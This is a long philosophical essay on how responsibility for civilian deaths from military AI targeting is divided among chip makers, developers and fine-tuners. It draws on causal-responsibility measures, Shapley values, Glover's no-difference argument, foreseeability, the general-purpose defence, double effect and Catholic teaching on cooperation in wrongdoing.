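If the first developer had refused, a rival would have stepped in, so the deaths do not depend on the first developer. They do depend on it if we imagine the first developer refusing and the rival still staying out. The rival did stay out in reality, so this imagined case keeps the rival's behavior as it was. Does keeping it the same count as a change to the case?

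Chockler and Halpern's definition counts in k only things that take a different value from their actual one. The rival keeps its actual value, so k is 0 and the first developer scores 1. Chockler's 2016 paper uses the same formula, 1/(k + 1), but defines k as the size of the smallest "witness", the set of things that the contingency fixes, whether or not they change. The rival is in that set, so k is 1 and the score falls to 1/2. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017), which studies who is to blame when a joint project fails, also counts what stays fixed, so it also gives 1/2.

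The later count suits the revised definition of causation in the 2015 paper *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, under which a contingency can hold other things only at their actual values. Nothing outside the cause changes under that definition, so there are no changes there to count. The two counts agree about the 11–0 election but differ in cases like this one, and the gap grows with the number of rivals. With four developers waiting behind the first, the first would still score 1 on the earlier count but only 1/5 on the later one.

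A third possible score is 0. Chockler and Halpern consider excluding contingencies that are too unreasonable to take seriously. If the rival was certain to step in, someone might exclude the possibility that the first developer refused and the rival stayed out. The deaths depend on the first developer only in that contingency, so without it the developer would not be a cause and would score 0. Halpern's 2014 paper handles such exclusions by ranking situations as more or less normal, and he accepts that this gives the person building the model a good deal of freedom. What counts as normal depends partly on what usually happens and partly on moral norms. Whether the developer scores 1, 1/2 or 0 therefore depends on a judgment about the rival that the mathematics cannot provide.

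Halpern also uses normality to represent a legal doctrine that would matter a great deal in variant B. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, the law treats Anne as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob throws the cigarette in maliciously. Applied strictly, this doctrine would mean that no supplier is a cause when a commander strikes civilians on purpose. Gardner, by contrast, thinks accomplices cause the wrong precisely through the principal's deliberate act.

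Measuring responsibility by the size of the witness can lower an agent's score when the agent has its own back-up plan. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the first. He scores 1 if he had no plan to use the second, but only 1/2 if he had planned to use it in case he missed the first, because the witness must then include holding back his second attempt. A developer could halve its score in the same way by arranging a spare route for the army to reach its model. The paper corrects this by not counting an agent's own later actions.

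The older count seems better for judging what the first developer did, even when the back-up belongs to a rival. The rival's readiness to sell is relevant to what a refusal would have achieved, but it does not change who supplied the model.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that these scores need not add up to 1. Five layers that each score 1 add up to 5, for example, so the scores are not shares of a total. The standard way to get shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation.

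The parties could join the project one at a time in different orders. A party's Shapley value, its share of the credit for the strike, is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival makes the strike possible. With five necessary parties, the strike becomes possible only when the last one arrives. Each party is last in one fifth of the orders, so each gets 1/5.

Now add the second developer, whose model would do just as well. There are six parties and 6! = 720 possible orders.

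1. The first developer makes the strike possible only if the chip maker, cloud host, fine-tuner and operator are all there already and the second developer is not.
2. So those four must fill the first four places, the first developer must come fifth, and the second developer must come last.
3. The four can arrive in 4! = 24 different orders, which gives the first developer 24/720 = 1/30.
4. The second developer is in the same position and also gets 1/30.
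5. The remaining 28/30 goes to the other four parties in equal parts, because each of them is still necessary, so each gets 7/30.

The developers' combined share has fallen from 1/5 to 1/15. A third interchangeable developer would reduce it to 1/35, or 1/105 each. The table compares the measures.

| Case | Party | Counting changes | Counting the witness | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary layers | Each layer | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
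| Rival developer ready but idle | Developer that supplied | 1 | 1/2 | 1/30 |
| Rival developer ready but idle | Idle rival | 0 | 0 | 1/30 |
| Rival developer ready but idle | Each other layer | 1 | 1 | 7/30 |
| Both models in use, either enough | Each developer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/30 |
| Both models in use, either enough | Each other layer | 1 | 1 | 7/30 |

The third row is a serious problem for using the Shapley value to assign blame. A company that supplied nothing gets the same share as the one whose model helped pick the building, because the calculation depends on what each group of parties could have done and ignores what they did. The officer's share also rises from 6/30 to 7/30 when a new developer enters the market, although he has done nothing different. This makes sense for bargaining, where a party that others can easily replace can't demand much, but little sense for wrongdoing.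 Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, raise a different worry, that the Shapley value can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a joint task, which may not fit people's intuitions about teamwork.

American tort law often declines to divide responsibility this way. If Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy under the doctrine of joint and several liability. Chockler and Halpern note the standard legal principle that one defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

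### "Someone else will supply it"

An AI developer may say that refusing to supply the military is pointless because a rival would supply it instead. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines this reasoning. In one of its cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone equally capable would otherwise take it.

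Glover distinguishes the excuse that the outcome would be the same without one's contribution from the excuse that the contribution is too small to matter. To answer the second, he imagines a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each villager with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would plainly do harm. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet the bowls end up empty. Glover concludes that an imperceptible harm still counts as a fraction of the whole. A chip maker that says its processors had too little to do with any one strike to matter is relying on the bandits' excuse. The developer, like Glover's scientist, argues that the outcome would be the same without its contribution, and adding up fractions does not answer that argument.

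Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness makes the scientist's argument precise. An act is blameworthy for an outcome to the extent that it made the outcome more likely than an alternative would have, with a discount if the alternative was costly. Suppose the developer expects the strike with probability 0.9 if it supplies the model and 0.7 if it refuses, since a rival would probably supply one instead. Its blameworthiness is the difference, 0.2. If refusing would cost it 30 on a scale where 100 would excuse anything, a 30% discount reduces its blameworthiness to 0.14. If the rival is certain to supply a model that is just as good, both probabilities are 0.9 and the developer's blameworthiness is zero.

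Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects that this lets too many people off. Suppose two assassins each know that the other is going to shoot. Neither makes the victim's death any more likely, so neither is responsible, and nobody answers for the murder. Beckers agrees that the first duty is to make the bad outcome less likely. But if an agent cannot do that, and could still have avoided being the one who causes it, he holds the agent responsible for causing it. His degree of responsibility adds two terms:

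(increase in the probability of the outcome) + α × (increase in the probability of causing it)

If the strike was certain either way, a perfectly replaceable developer scores 0 on the first term and α × 1 on the second. Its total is therefore α, the weight that Beckers leaves open for being the one who does it. Someone who cares only about results will set α at 0, while Gardner, given his view of the arms dealer, would presumably set it high. Once the facts are settled, the remaining disagreement in the no-difference argument is over α, and I do not see how a better formula could settle it.

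Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a related difficulty in which a group of fishermen all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each reasonably believed that the others would overfish whatever he did, each has very little blame, perhaps much less than an equal share, although together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest first judging the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them, though they admit that the method of division needs more work. Two developers are in much the same position if each sells to the army because it is sure the other will.

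### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

So far we have assumed that refusing changes nothing, but this is a factual claim and often a doubtful one. A substitute may arrive late, cost more or work differently. The best recent evidence is the US Defense Department's move away from Anthropic's Claude model in 2026, after a dispute over two uses the company objected to.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that the move from Anthropic to competing providers was about two-thirds complete, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. He said alternatives including OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. A presidential directive gave military units and defence contractors until 29 September to remove all Anthropic software. The break with Anthropic came in March at the latest, because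 by 27 August the government had been under a preliminary injunction for more than five months. The department therefore took at least two months to get about two-thirds of the way, and it had at least six months to finish.

This partly supports the developer who says "someone else will", since at least two other companies were able and willing to supply the army. But a delay of months can still matter in a war. Suppose a refusal leaves the commander in variant B without a targeting system for three months, in which he would otherwise have ordered three strikes like the one on the apartment building. If three in ten such strikes depend on the system, as in the earlier scoring, the refusal prevents 0.9 strikes on average, or about 36 deaths, during those months and none afterward.

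However, a transition that takes months does not necessarily leave an army without a model for that long, because units can keep using the old one until the new one is ready. Michael's remark about minimal disruption suggests that many of them did, though he had reason to make the move sound smooth. The judge in Anthropic's lawsuit found that the company had no back-door access to models already running in national security systems, so it could not have forced a faster transition. A developer probably causes more delay by refusing before the first deployment than by objecting after it.

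Refusal also forces the customer to pay for new integration and testing, and if few suppliers remain, they can charge more. The supplier that refuses may also face retaliation. The same judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula a supplier that expects such treatment is less to blame for giving in. A worse substitute can also be a reason not to refuse. If it confuses apartment buildings with command posts more often than the original did, then in variant A, where the officer wants to spare civilians, refusing may lead to deaths.

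The remaining reply is that a refusal sets an example, which may encourage other firms to refuse or make it harder for them to claim that everyone sells. Glover took such side effects seriously, but they are difficult to predict, and Anthropic's objection did not stop its competitors from taking over the work. An example is more likely to matter where a handful of firms could deny the army something if they all refused. That is probably truer of advanced chips than of language models, so the argument that somebody else would step in is weaker for a leading chip maker than for a model developer.

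## Foreseeable use and the general-purpose defence

In the comparisons so far, the chip maker was less to blame than the fine-tuner mainly because it knew less about the unit. How much must a supplier know before it shares responsibility for a customer's wrongdoing, and when should it have found out? Suppliers of general-purpose models can also use the general-purpose defence, the argument made by the engineer who compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines.

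### Some customers, this customer, this strike

A developer that sells to the public knows that some of its customers will do wrong. Suppose it has a million customers, and one in ten thousand will use the model for something seriously harmful. It can be practically certain that it is serving about a hundred wrongdoers, but any given customer is very unlikely to be one of them. These odds give it no reason to turn away any particular person. But a hundred wrongdoers can do a lot of damage, so the developer has a reason to take precautions that apply to everyone, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

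Knowing that this customer does wrong is a different matter. In variant B, the fine-tuner's support staff have watched the unit approve strikes on occupied homes. If four of the last ten strikes were unlawful, the firm should expect something similar from the next ten, even though it cannot say which buildings they will hit. Similarly, if a shopkeeper sells a rifle to a man who has sworn to shoot one of his brothers, not knowing which brother it will be would not excuse the sale.

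Suppliers hardly ever know of a particular wrong in advance. An engineer from the fine-tuner might be in the operations room when the apartment building comes up on the screen, but nobody from the chip maker will be. If responsibility required this much knowledge, a company could supply the worst unit in the war for years and never be an accomplice. The law sometimes does require it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites a 2012 American appeal ruling in a copyright case against YouTube, under which a service provider must be aware of specific infringements, not just a general risk. That rule may be sensible for a website with millions of users it doesn't know, but it makes much less sense for a firm whose engineers talk to the same air force unit every week.

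### Choosing not to look

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes formal measures of what a company knows, separates three forms of culpable ignorance. A company is negligent if it passively fails to ask. If it never set up reasonable systems for finding out, it has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as if it knew. It is wilfully blind if it is aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The evidence for wilful blindness is that the company chose not to run an easy check that would almost certainly have given it the answer.

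Suppose the fine-tuner's system records its confidence in each target and how long the officer looked at the entry. An engineer offers to spend an afternoon counting the homes that the unit struck on weak evidence. Her manager tells her not to, because the firm would have to act on the result. He evidently suspects that the count would reveal a problem, since he would otherwise have no reason to fear it.

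A manager who avoids seeing the figures is perhaps less callous than one who reads them and carries on, if he would have cancelled the contract on seeing them. But his ignorance doesn't excuse him, because he arranged it to keep the contract, and the people in the buildings run the same risk either way.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI developer cannot claim ignorance of risks identified in its system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when it was predictable from the company's own clinical data. This is convincing when the logs contain a clear warning that someone should have read, but less so when the warning is one line among billions and nobody had reason to look for it. Missing a warning like that is negligence at most.

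If companies are responsible only for harms they know about, a cautious lawyer will advise them not to look for any. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* raises this problem for false statements by AI systems, where the legal rules may discourage companies from having people correct the output. One solution is to make looking for harms a duty in itself. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) does this for AI assistants. A developer that encourages its users to rely on it owes them a duty of care, which includes looking for harms that only show up across many conversations, so failing to know about those harms is itself a breach. The developer only has to look as far as is reasonable.

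The fine-tuner has helped to put the people in the apartment building in danger without asking them, which seems at least as good a reason to make it check as their trust would be. Its duty to them cannot come from trust, because they never relied on it.

### Trusilo and Danks on foreseeable military use

Many AI developers never intended their systems for military use. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that such developers are still responsible for military uses they could reasonably have foreseen. They consider only civilian AI, not systems designed for security purposes.

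1. People are answerable for outcomes of their actions that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend them or think of them.
2. AI can strengthen almost any other technology, and people in the industry widely recognise this.
3. Developers can therefore reasonably foresee that people will use civilian AI in conflicts.
4. So developers have *prima facie* responsibility for those uses, meaning responsibility that stands unless something removes it.
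5. They can reduce or remove it by taking steps to make the foreseeable harm less likely.

Trusilo and Danks support the first step with two examples. In the first, an evil machine kills a random person whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A person who breathes at that rate without knowing about the machine causes a death but is not morally liable for it. In the second, a person who throws a rock at someone's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land.

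There is a good deal of evidence for the third step. Ukraine used commercial facial recognition from Clearview AI to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Palantir, a data company with many military clients, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an adapted version of an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no sign that EleutherAI had meant the model for war. They also expect people to use civilian AI for logistics and for disinformation campaigns that stop short of war, and they warn that civilian systems may become military targets once armies depend on them.

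They propose three ways for developers to reduce their responsibility. The first is to test, before release, how much a model improves its users' ability to fight. The developer asks panels of non-experts, such as college students, and experts, such as experienced commanders, to use the model, and compares how well they do. This could show that a model helps amateurs plan an attack, but developers would learn little from it about the commander in variant B, who has professional staff and whose fault is not a lack of skill.

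Trusilo and Danks also want developers to hide watermarks in a model's weights and outputs, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to its source. They knew of no such watermarks in weights, though they saw no technical obstacle, and investigators could check the weights only if they got hold of the system. A watermark helps establish who supplied a tool after someone has misused it, but it makes misuse less likely only if the user is afraid of being traced. By Trusilo and Danks's own standard, it should therefore remove little of the developer's responsibility.

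Finally, developers should monitor their systems for conflict-related use and report it through a government-led channel. This is the only one of the three steps from which a developer learns much about a particular customer. It works well against a terrorist group, but when the customer is the government's own army, the developer would be reporting the army to the government it serves.

### Steel, electricity and maps

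One objection to a foreseeability test is that it would hold too many suppliers responsible. A steel maker can be sure that some of its steel will end up in artillery shells, an electricity company knows that air bases run on electricity, and mapmakers know that armies buy maps. If foreseeing military use is enough, all of them share responsibility for every war crime in which their products play a part.

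Trusilo and Danks consider a similar objection about the makers of hammers and answer that AI is different in kind from earlier technologies. AI can design a new missile, combine data from many sensors or coordinate a strike, whereas aircraft technology lets a missile fly but can do none of these things. This distinguishes AI from aircraft, but it does little to distinguish AI from electricity, which also improves nearly every other technology.

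*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a still broader principle from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would by default hold everyone causally relevant to a harm fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Other considerations can override this default. The paper objects that blaming someone who at the time lacked the foresight or power to prevent the harm backdates their responsibility.

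If the electricity company has *prima facie* responsibility for war crimes, then so does almost every business in the country. Even if they can all easily discharge it, a responsibility that broad doesn't help anyone decide what to do. It would be better to narrow the principle in two ways.

First, the supplier must foresee a wrong, not just a military use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* separates two meanings of "dual use". In the older, strategic sense, a technology has both civilian and military uses. In the newer, moral sense, it can do both good and harm. A drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress is dual-use in the older sense, but treating them with it is beneficial. Much of what Trusilo and Danks show to be foreseeable is simply use in war, such as identifying dead soldiers, which an army can do without wronging anyone.

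Second, the supplier must be able to do something about the wrong without unreasonable hardship. A steel maker cannot make steel that is impossible to turn into shells, and an electricity company may be unable to cut off an air base without cutting off the town around it. A publisher that sells road atlases in bookshops has no practical way to keep them from officers. But if an army pays the publisher to mark likely command posts on a map of an enemy city, the publisher can check the marks and refuse the job. It still makes maps, but its position is now much like the fine-tuner's. The objection about steel and electricity is therefore a good reply to anyone who blames a supplier just for foreseeing military use, but it does not excuse a supplier that works closely with one army.

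### The argument from generality

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that model creators, like the developers of web browsers, calculators and word processors, cannot rule out harmful use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to the telephone system, since people defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Santa Clara University's *ethics is more important than technology* cites a much older form of the general idea, the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum* (abuse does not take away use). For example, a knife that can kill is still useful for cutting vegetables. The essay accepts the maxim for smaller technologies but rejects it for any that could wipe out humanity.

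Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find the general-purpose defence intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. They identify six factors that explain when the defence is persuasive, so on their account generality does not always excuse a supplier.

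Spelled out, the defence has four premises:

1. The model has a great many uses, most of them harmless or good.
2. The supplier cannot prevent the harmful uses without ruining the good ones.
3. Each harmful use is the free choice of a user, who is answerable for it.
4. If suppliers were answerable too, society would lose much of the benefit.

The conclusion is that the supplier is not responsible for the harmful uses.

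How many uses a model has depends partly on how one describes them. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) considers a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model looks very general if its use is described as "social media" and very narrow if its use is described as predicting the next word. The paper proposes counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that test, a model whose interface only returns a ranked list of targets is not general, even if the model could do other things.

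Specialised tools can also have good uses. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* contrasts the North Vietnamese army, which it assumes fought a just war with the AK-47, with the Soviet soldiers who carried the same rifle in Afghanistan. The rifle had good and bad users, but its designer could hardly call it a general-purpose product.

The premise that developers cannot prevent harmful use is largely true of the model itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses the computer scientist Ed Felten's phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the hope that a computer could do everything except harmful things. A device too limited to design a bioweapon, such as a toaster, is also too limited for most other uses. Still, a developer that cannot block every harmful use can often block some, and it can stop serving a customer without changing the model.

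On Gardner's account, accomplices always contribute through somebody else's choice, so the user's free choice makes the user the principal but does not rule out accomplices. In *A Tech Blame Game*, Ware criticises the roboticist Marc Raibert for treating his robots as neutral and only their applications as good or bad. She finds this position naive or wilfully ignorant when the dangerous applications are so easy to foresee.

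The fear of losing the benefits of general-purpose tools is serious. Howard expects that if the law made developers liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. But this is an argument about liability, and a supplier can be morally responsible for something that courts would be wrong to punish. Perhaps fraud victims should not be able to sue the phone company, but it would still be wrong for the company to keep a line open for a man it knows is using it for fraud.

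### One model, two sales

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to anyone with a credit card, and an officer in the commander's unit opens an account in his own name and uses it to summarise intelligence reports. The general-purpose defence works well here. The developer knows only that some of its customers will do harm, and it has no particular reason to suspect this one. Refusing everyone to stop him would be absurd. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the builders of a base model need not know how anyone will fine-tune it or for what purpose, and recommend that regulators focus on particular uses. A group that publishes its weights, as EleutherAI did, does not even have a list of customers. It can be held responsible for deciding to publish, but hardly for everything that strangers do with the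 model afterwards.

Export rules take a similar approach. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and the European Union's dual-use regulation cover software for developing weapons but exclude software that is "generally available to the public".

Now suppose the developer sells the same model to the defence ministry under a contract that names the commander's unit and lists target analysis among the uses. The model is as general as before, but the developer now knows who the customer is and what it wants the model for. It can ask questions before signing, and it can refuse the sale without taking the model away from anyone else. The model's generality therefore no longer excuses the developer from answering for target analysis.

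This takes away one of the developer's excuses, so the developer now needs to justify the sale with evidence about this army. That does not make the developer an accomplice, since the army may have a good record and very careful officers.

Many contracts are broader than that. A ministry may buy one model for payroll, translation, vehicle maintenance and intelligence, and the developer may not know which office is using it for what. The general-purpose defence is then somewhat stronger, since most of these uses are harmless. The Cato Institute (2021) contrasts neutral tools such as hammers, whose users decide what to do with them, with Silk Road, an online market that had lawful uses but was overwhelmingly used for illegal trade. A defence ministry as a whole does not normally resemble Silk Road, but one unit inside it might. Because the ministry is a single customer, the developer can also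 ask which offices will use the model and exclude some.

Few suppliers with such a contract could honestly say they had never considered lethal use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) surveyed commercial AI firms about working with the US Defense Department. Nearly 65% of participants were comfortable with the department using AI for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. Ethical concerns also seemed to matter less to a firm's decision than the difficulty and cost of carrying out a contract. A firm can be comfortable with lethal use without doing wrong, since armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. But a firm that accepts lethal use has foreseen it, so it has to ask what would make that use unlawful and whether this customer is likely to use AI in that way.

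### What the supplier can see afterwards

If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep monitoring customers after the sale. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify giving online platforms a broad shield against liability, partly because platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. When monitoring is cheap, developers also have less moral excuse for not knowing how customers use their models. Trusilo and Danks go further and dismiss privacy as an objection to monitoring, since companies already make money from their users' data. But misusing data in one way does not give a company a good reason to read everything.

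Logs are also limited evidence of intent. A request to rank twenty buildings looks the same whether the officer wants to spare the civilians inside or does not care about them. A developer is more likely to notice a pattern, such as a unit that keeps lowering its confidence threshold or tells the model to leave estimates of civilian deaths out of its reports. Monitoring therefore mostly informs a developer about a customer's conduct, and seldom about a particular strike in time to stop it.

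A developer may see none of the requests made to its system on a classified network, which the military keeps separate from the public internet. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* distinguishes a system designed to protect privacy, which legitimately limits what the developer has to find out, from one designed so that the developer cannot know what it ought to know. A developer is wilfully blind if it suggests a closed network to avoid awkward discoveries, but not if it accepts one because the army insists, since armies have good reasons to hide their plans from the enemy.

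The army's good reason for secrecy does not automatically give the developer a good reason to sell. The developer knew when it signed that it would not be able to see how the army used the model, so it must answer for that decision on the evidence it had at the time. It could have looked at the army's record in earlier wars and asked whether anyone independent would have access to the network. Having accepted the secrecy, it cannot later excuse itself by saying that nobody told it how the model was used.

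A classified network conceals the officers' requests from the developer, but journalists and neighbours can still see a destroyed apartment building. If credible reports keep linking the same unit to strikes on civilians, the developer has evidence about this customer, even though it may not know whether its model picked any of the buildings. It can ask the ministry, and if the ministry refuses to answer, the developer has a reason not to renew the contract.

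## Double effect and cooperation in wrongdoing

A company whose model helped to pick the apartment building may say that it foresaw civilian deaths but did not intend them. This defence relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Trusilo and Danks hold developers responsible for foreseeable uses regardless of intent, but this does not defeat the defence, because people can be responsible for a harm and still have had a good enough reason to cause it.

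Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had condemned killing in self-defence as a product of excessive self-love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Aquinas allowed it because one act can have two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and the defender need intend only the first. He added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

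Later theologians turned this into a general test. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to outweigh it.

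### Two bombers

The standard example compares two pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that his bombs will also kill people who live nearby. Suppose both are certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions, because the deaths are his means of frightening the enemy. The tactical bomber meets both, but he must also meet the fourth, and destroying a small workshop would not justify flattening the district around it.

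In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, Uniacke (2013) distinguishes intended from foreseen harm by asking whether the agent would still have achieved their aim if the harm had not occurred. A driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid some children, knowing that she will hit a pedestrian. She would still have achieved her aim if the pedestrian had somehow escaped, so she foresees the harm but does not intend it. Likewise, the tactical bomber's plan could succeed even if the factory's neighbours survived, but the terror bomber's plan would fail if everyone survived.

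A harm is not permissible merely because it is unintended. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might not intend the patient's death, but the act would still be wrong. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. Good intentions do not excuse a tactical bomber who could wait an hour for a school to empty but does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the tactical bombers in philosophers' examples never seem to have a duty to warn anyone, although the customary laws of war require an effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. In connection with drone strikes, First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who blamed "double-think about double effect" for Catholics' easy conscience about modern war.

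### How close is too close?

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber can pass Uniacke's kind of test. The bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. If they then turned out to be alive, his plan would have worked just as well, so strictly speaking he does not intend their deaths. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that reading intentions this narrowly makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

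Defenders of double effect can reply that being blown up and dying are too close together for anyone to intend the first without the second, but nobody has said convincingly how close is too close. Traditional Catholic moralists let a surgeon remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, treating the foetus's death as a side effect, but forbid an abortion even to save her life. In both operations the surgeon wants the woman to live and knows that the foetus will die. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish the two cases but have not agreed on any.

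Warren Quinn's solution, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), was to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. He called this direct agency. The terror bomber exercises it because he needs civilians under his bombs, even if it would be enough for him that they seemed dead. The tactical bomber does not, because the civilians' presence doesn't serve his purpose and he would prefer the streets empty. Quinn thought direct agency harder to justify, though not always wrong, because it treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes.

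Some acts that look permissible also fail Quinn's test. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient deliberately involves the patient, and if the operation fails, the harm comes from that involvement. The patient's consent and hope of benefit probably explain why the surgeon may operate, but neither is part of double effect. Critics of the doctrine generalise the point and say that justification depends entirely on such separate considerations.

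People may also judge an act first and then decide whether its harm was intended. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Two people who agree on the facts may therefore disagree about whether deaths were intended or a side effect, because one dislikes defence contractors and the other admires them.

### Harm that passes through another person

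A pilot drops the bomb himself, whereas the harm from a supplier's product depends on what a customer later decides to do. The encyclopedia article *Double Effect and Dual Use* draws a parallel between double effect and the problem of technologies with good and bad uses. Uniacke accepts the resemblance but notes that double effect typically involves direct and nearly certain harm, while a scientist or supplier often cannot tell how likely misuse is.

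She sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not cover harms that other people commit, and she tests the idea on three cases. In the first, the swerving driver hits the pedestrian only because someone else jostles him into her path. In the second, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless a man reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and he refuses, foreseeing that they will carry out the threat. In the third, someone takes a job as a bartender, almost certain that, despite taking care, he will one day serve a customer who drives drunk and perhaps kills somebody. The bartender supplies the drink, whereas the man who refuses gives the Gestapo no means of hurting the hostage.

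Uniacke concludes that a person must answer for another's wrong if he can reasonably foresee it and his own act provides the means or the opportunity. He also has a stronger duty to prevent the wrong than a stranger does. A supplier that foresees misuse, even without intending it, therefore still has a duty to prevent it after the sale.

Her argument does not determine how much justification the bartender needs compared with the brewer or the farmer who grew the barley. Catholic theologians address that question with the doctrine of cooperation in wrongdoing.

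### Formal and material cooperation

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned an opinion about a servant who lends his shoulders or carries the ladder so that his master can climb through a window and rape a young woman. It held that the servant does not sin gravely if he helps because he fears ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, points out that such a servant need not want the crime to happen.

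Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian priest whose manual of moral theology became a standard authority, gave the distinction between formal and material cooperation its lasting form. He held that formal cooperation contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will and is always wrong. Material cooperation contributes only to the bad action, which the helper does not intend. It is permissible if the helper's act is good or morally neutral in itself and he has a just reason for it. The graver the wrong and the more closely his help is connected with it, the stronger that reason must be.

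Theologians still disagree about what "contributing to the will" means. Grisez (1997), in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, counts cooperation as formal only if the helper shares some part of the wrongdoer's bad intention. His example is two police officers who keep protesters away from an abortion clinic, where he and his Church believe wrongdoing takes place. One officer has invested in the clinic and wants it to be busy, so he cooperates formally. The other opposes abortion but does the same work because she is afraid of losing her job, so she cooperates materially.

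Flannery reads Liguori more strictly. Liguori thought a servant who carried love letters to his master's mistress cooperated formally even if he did it out of fear, since the letters helped sustain the affair. On this reading, a helper can join in a wrong without sharing its purpose, if what he does makes sense only as part of it. The US Catholic bishops take a similar view in the *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025). They count direct participation as formal cooperation even when the participant has a different purpose, and they also count approving a wrong or "giving specific direction about carrying it out".

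Even on Grisez's narrower account, a person can cooperate formally in something she abhors. Christine manages an agency for temporary workers and wants a contract with a company that expects some of its "hostesses" to provide sex. The company suggests that an escort service supply the women while Christine's agency passes the bills and payments through its books. She finds the prostitution repugnant, but she needs the escort service to do its part or she loses the contract. Grisez's earlier *Living a Christian Life* states that cooperation is formal if one's own plan includes the other person's success in carrying out the wrong. Theologians call such cases implicitly formal. The bishops close a related loophole by forbidding Catholic hospitals to set up a separate body to run procedures that the Church condemns.

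Material cooperation also has grades. It is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself and mediate if he only provides aid for it. Mediate cooperation is proximate when the aid is closely connected with the act and remote when it is not. The encyclopedia article *Sin, Cooperation in* gives the example of a sinful operation, where the anaesthetist's cooperation is proximate and that of the nurse who prepares the instruments is remote.

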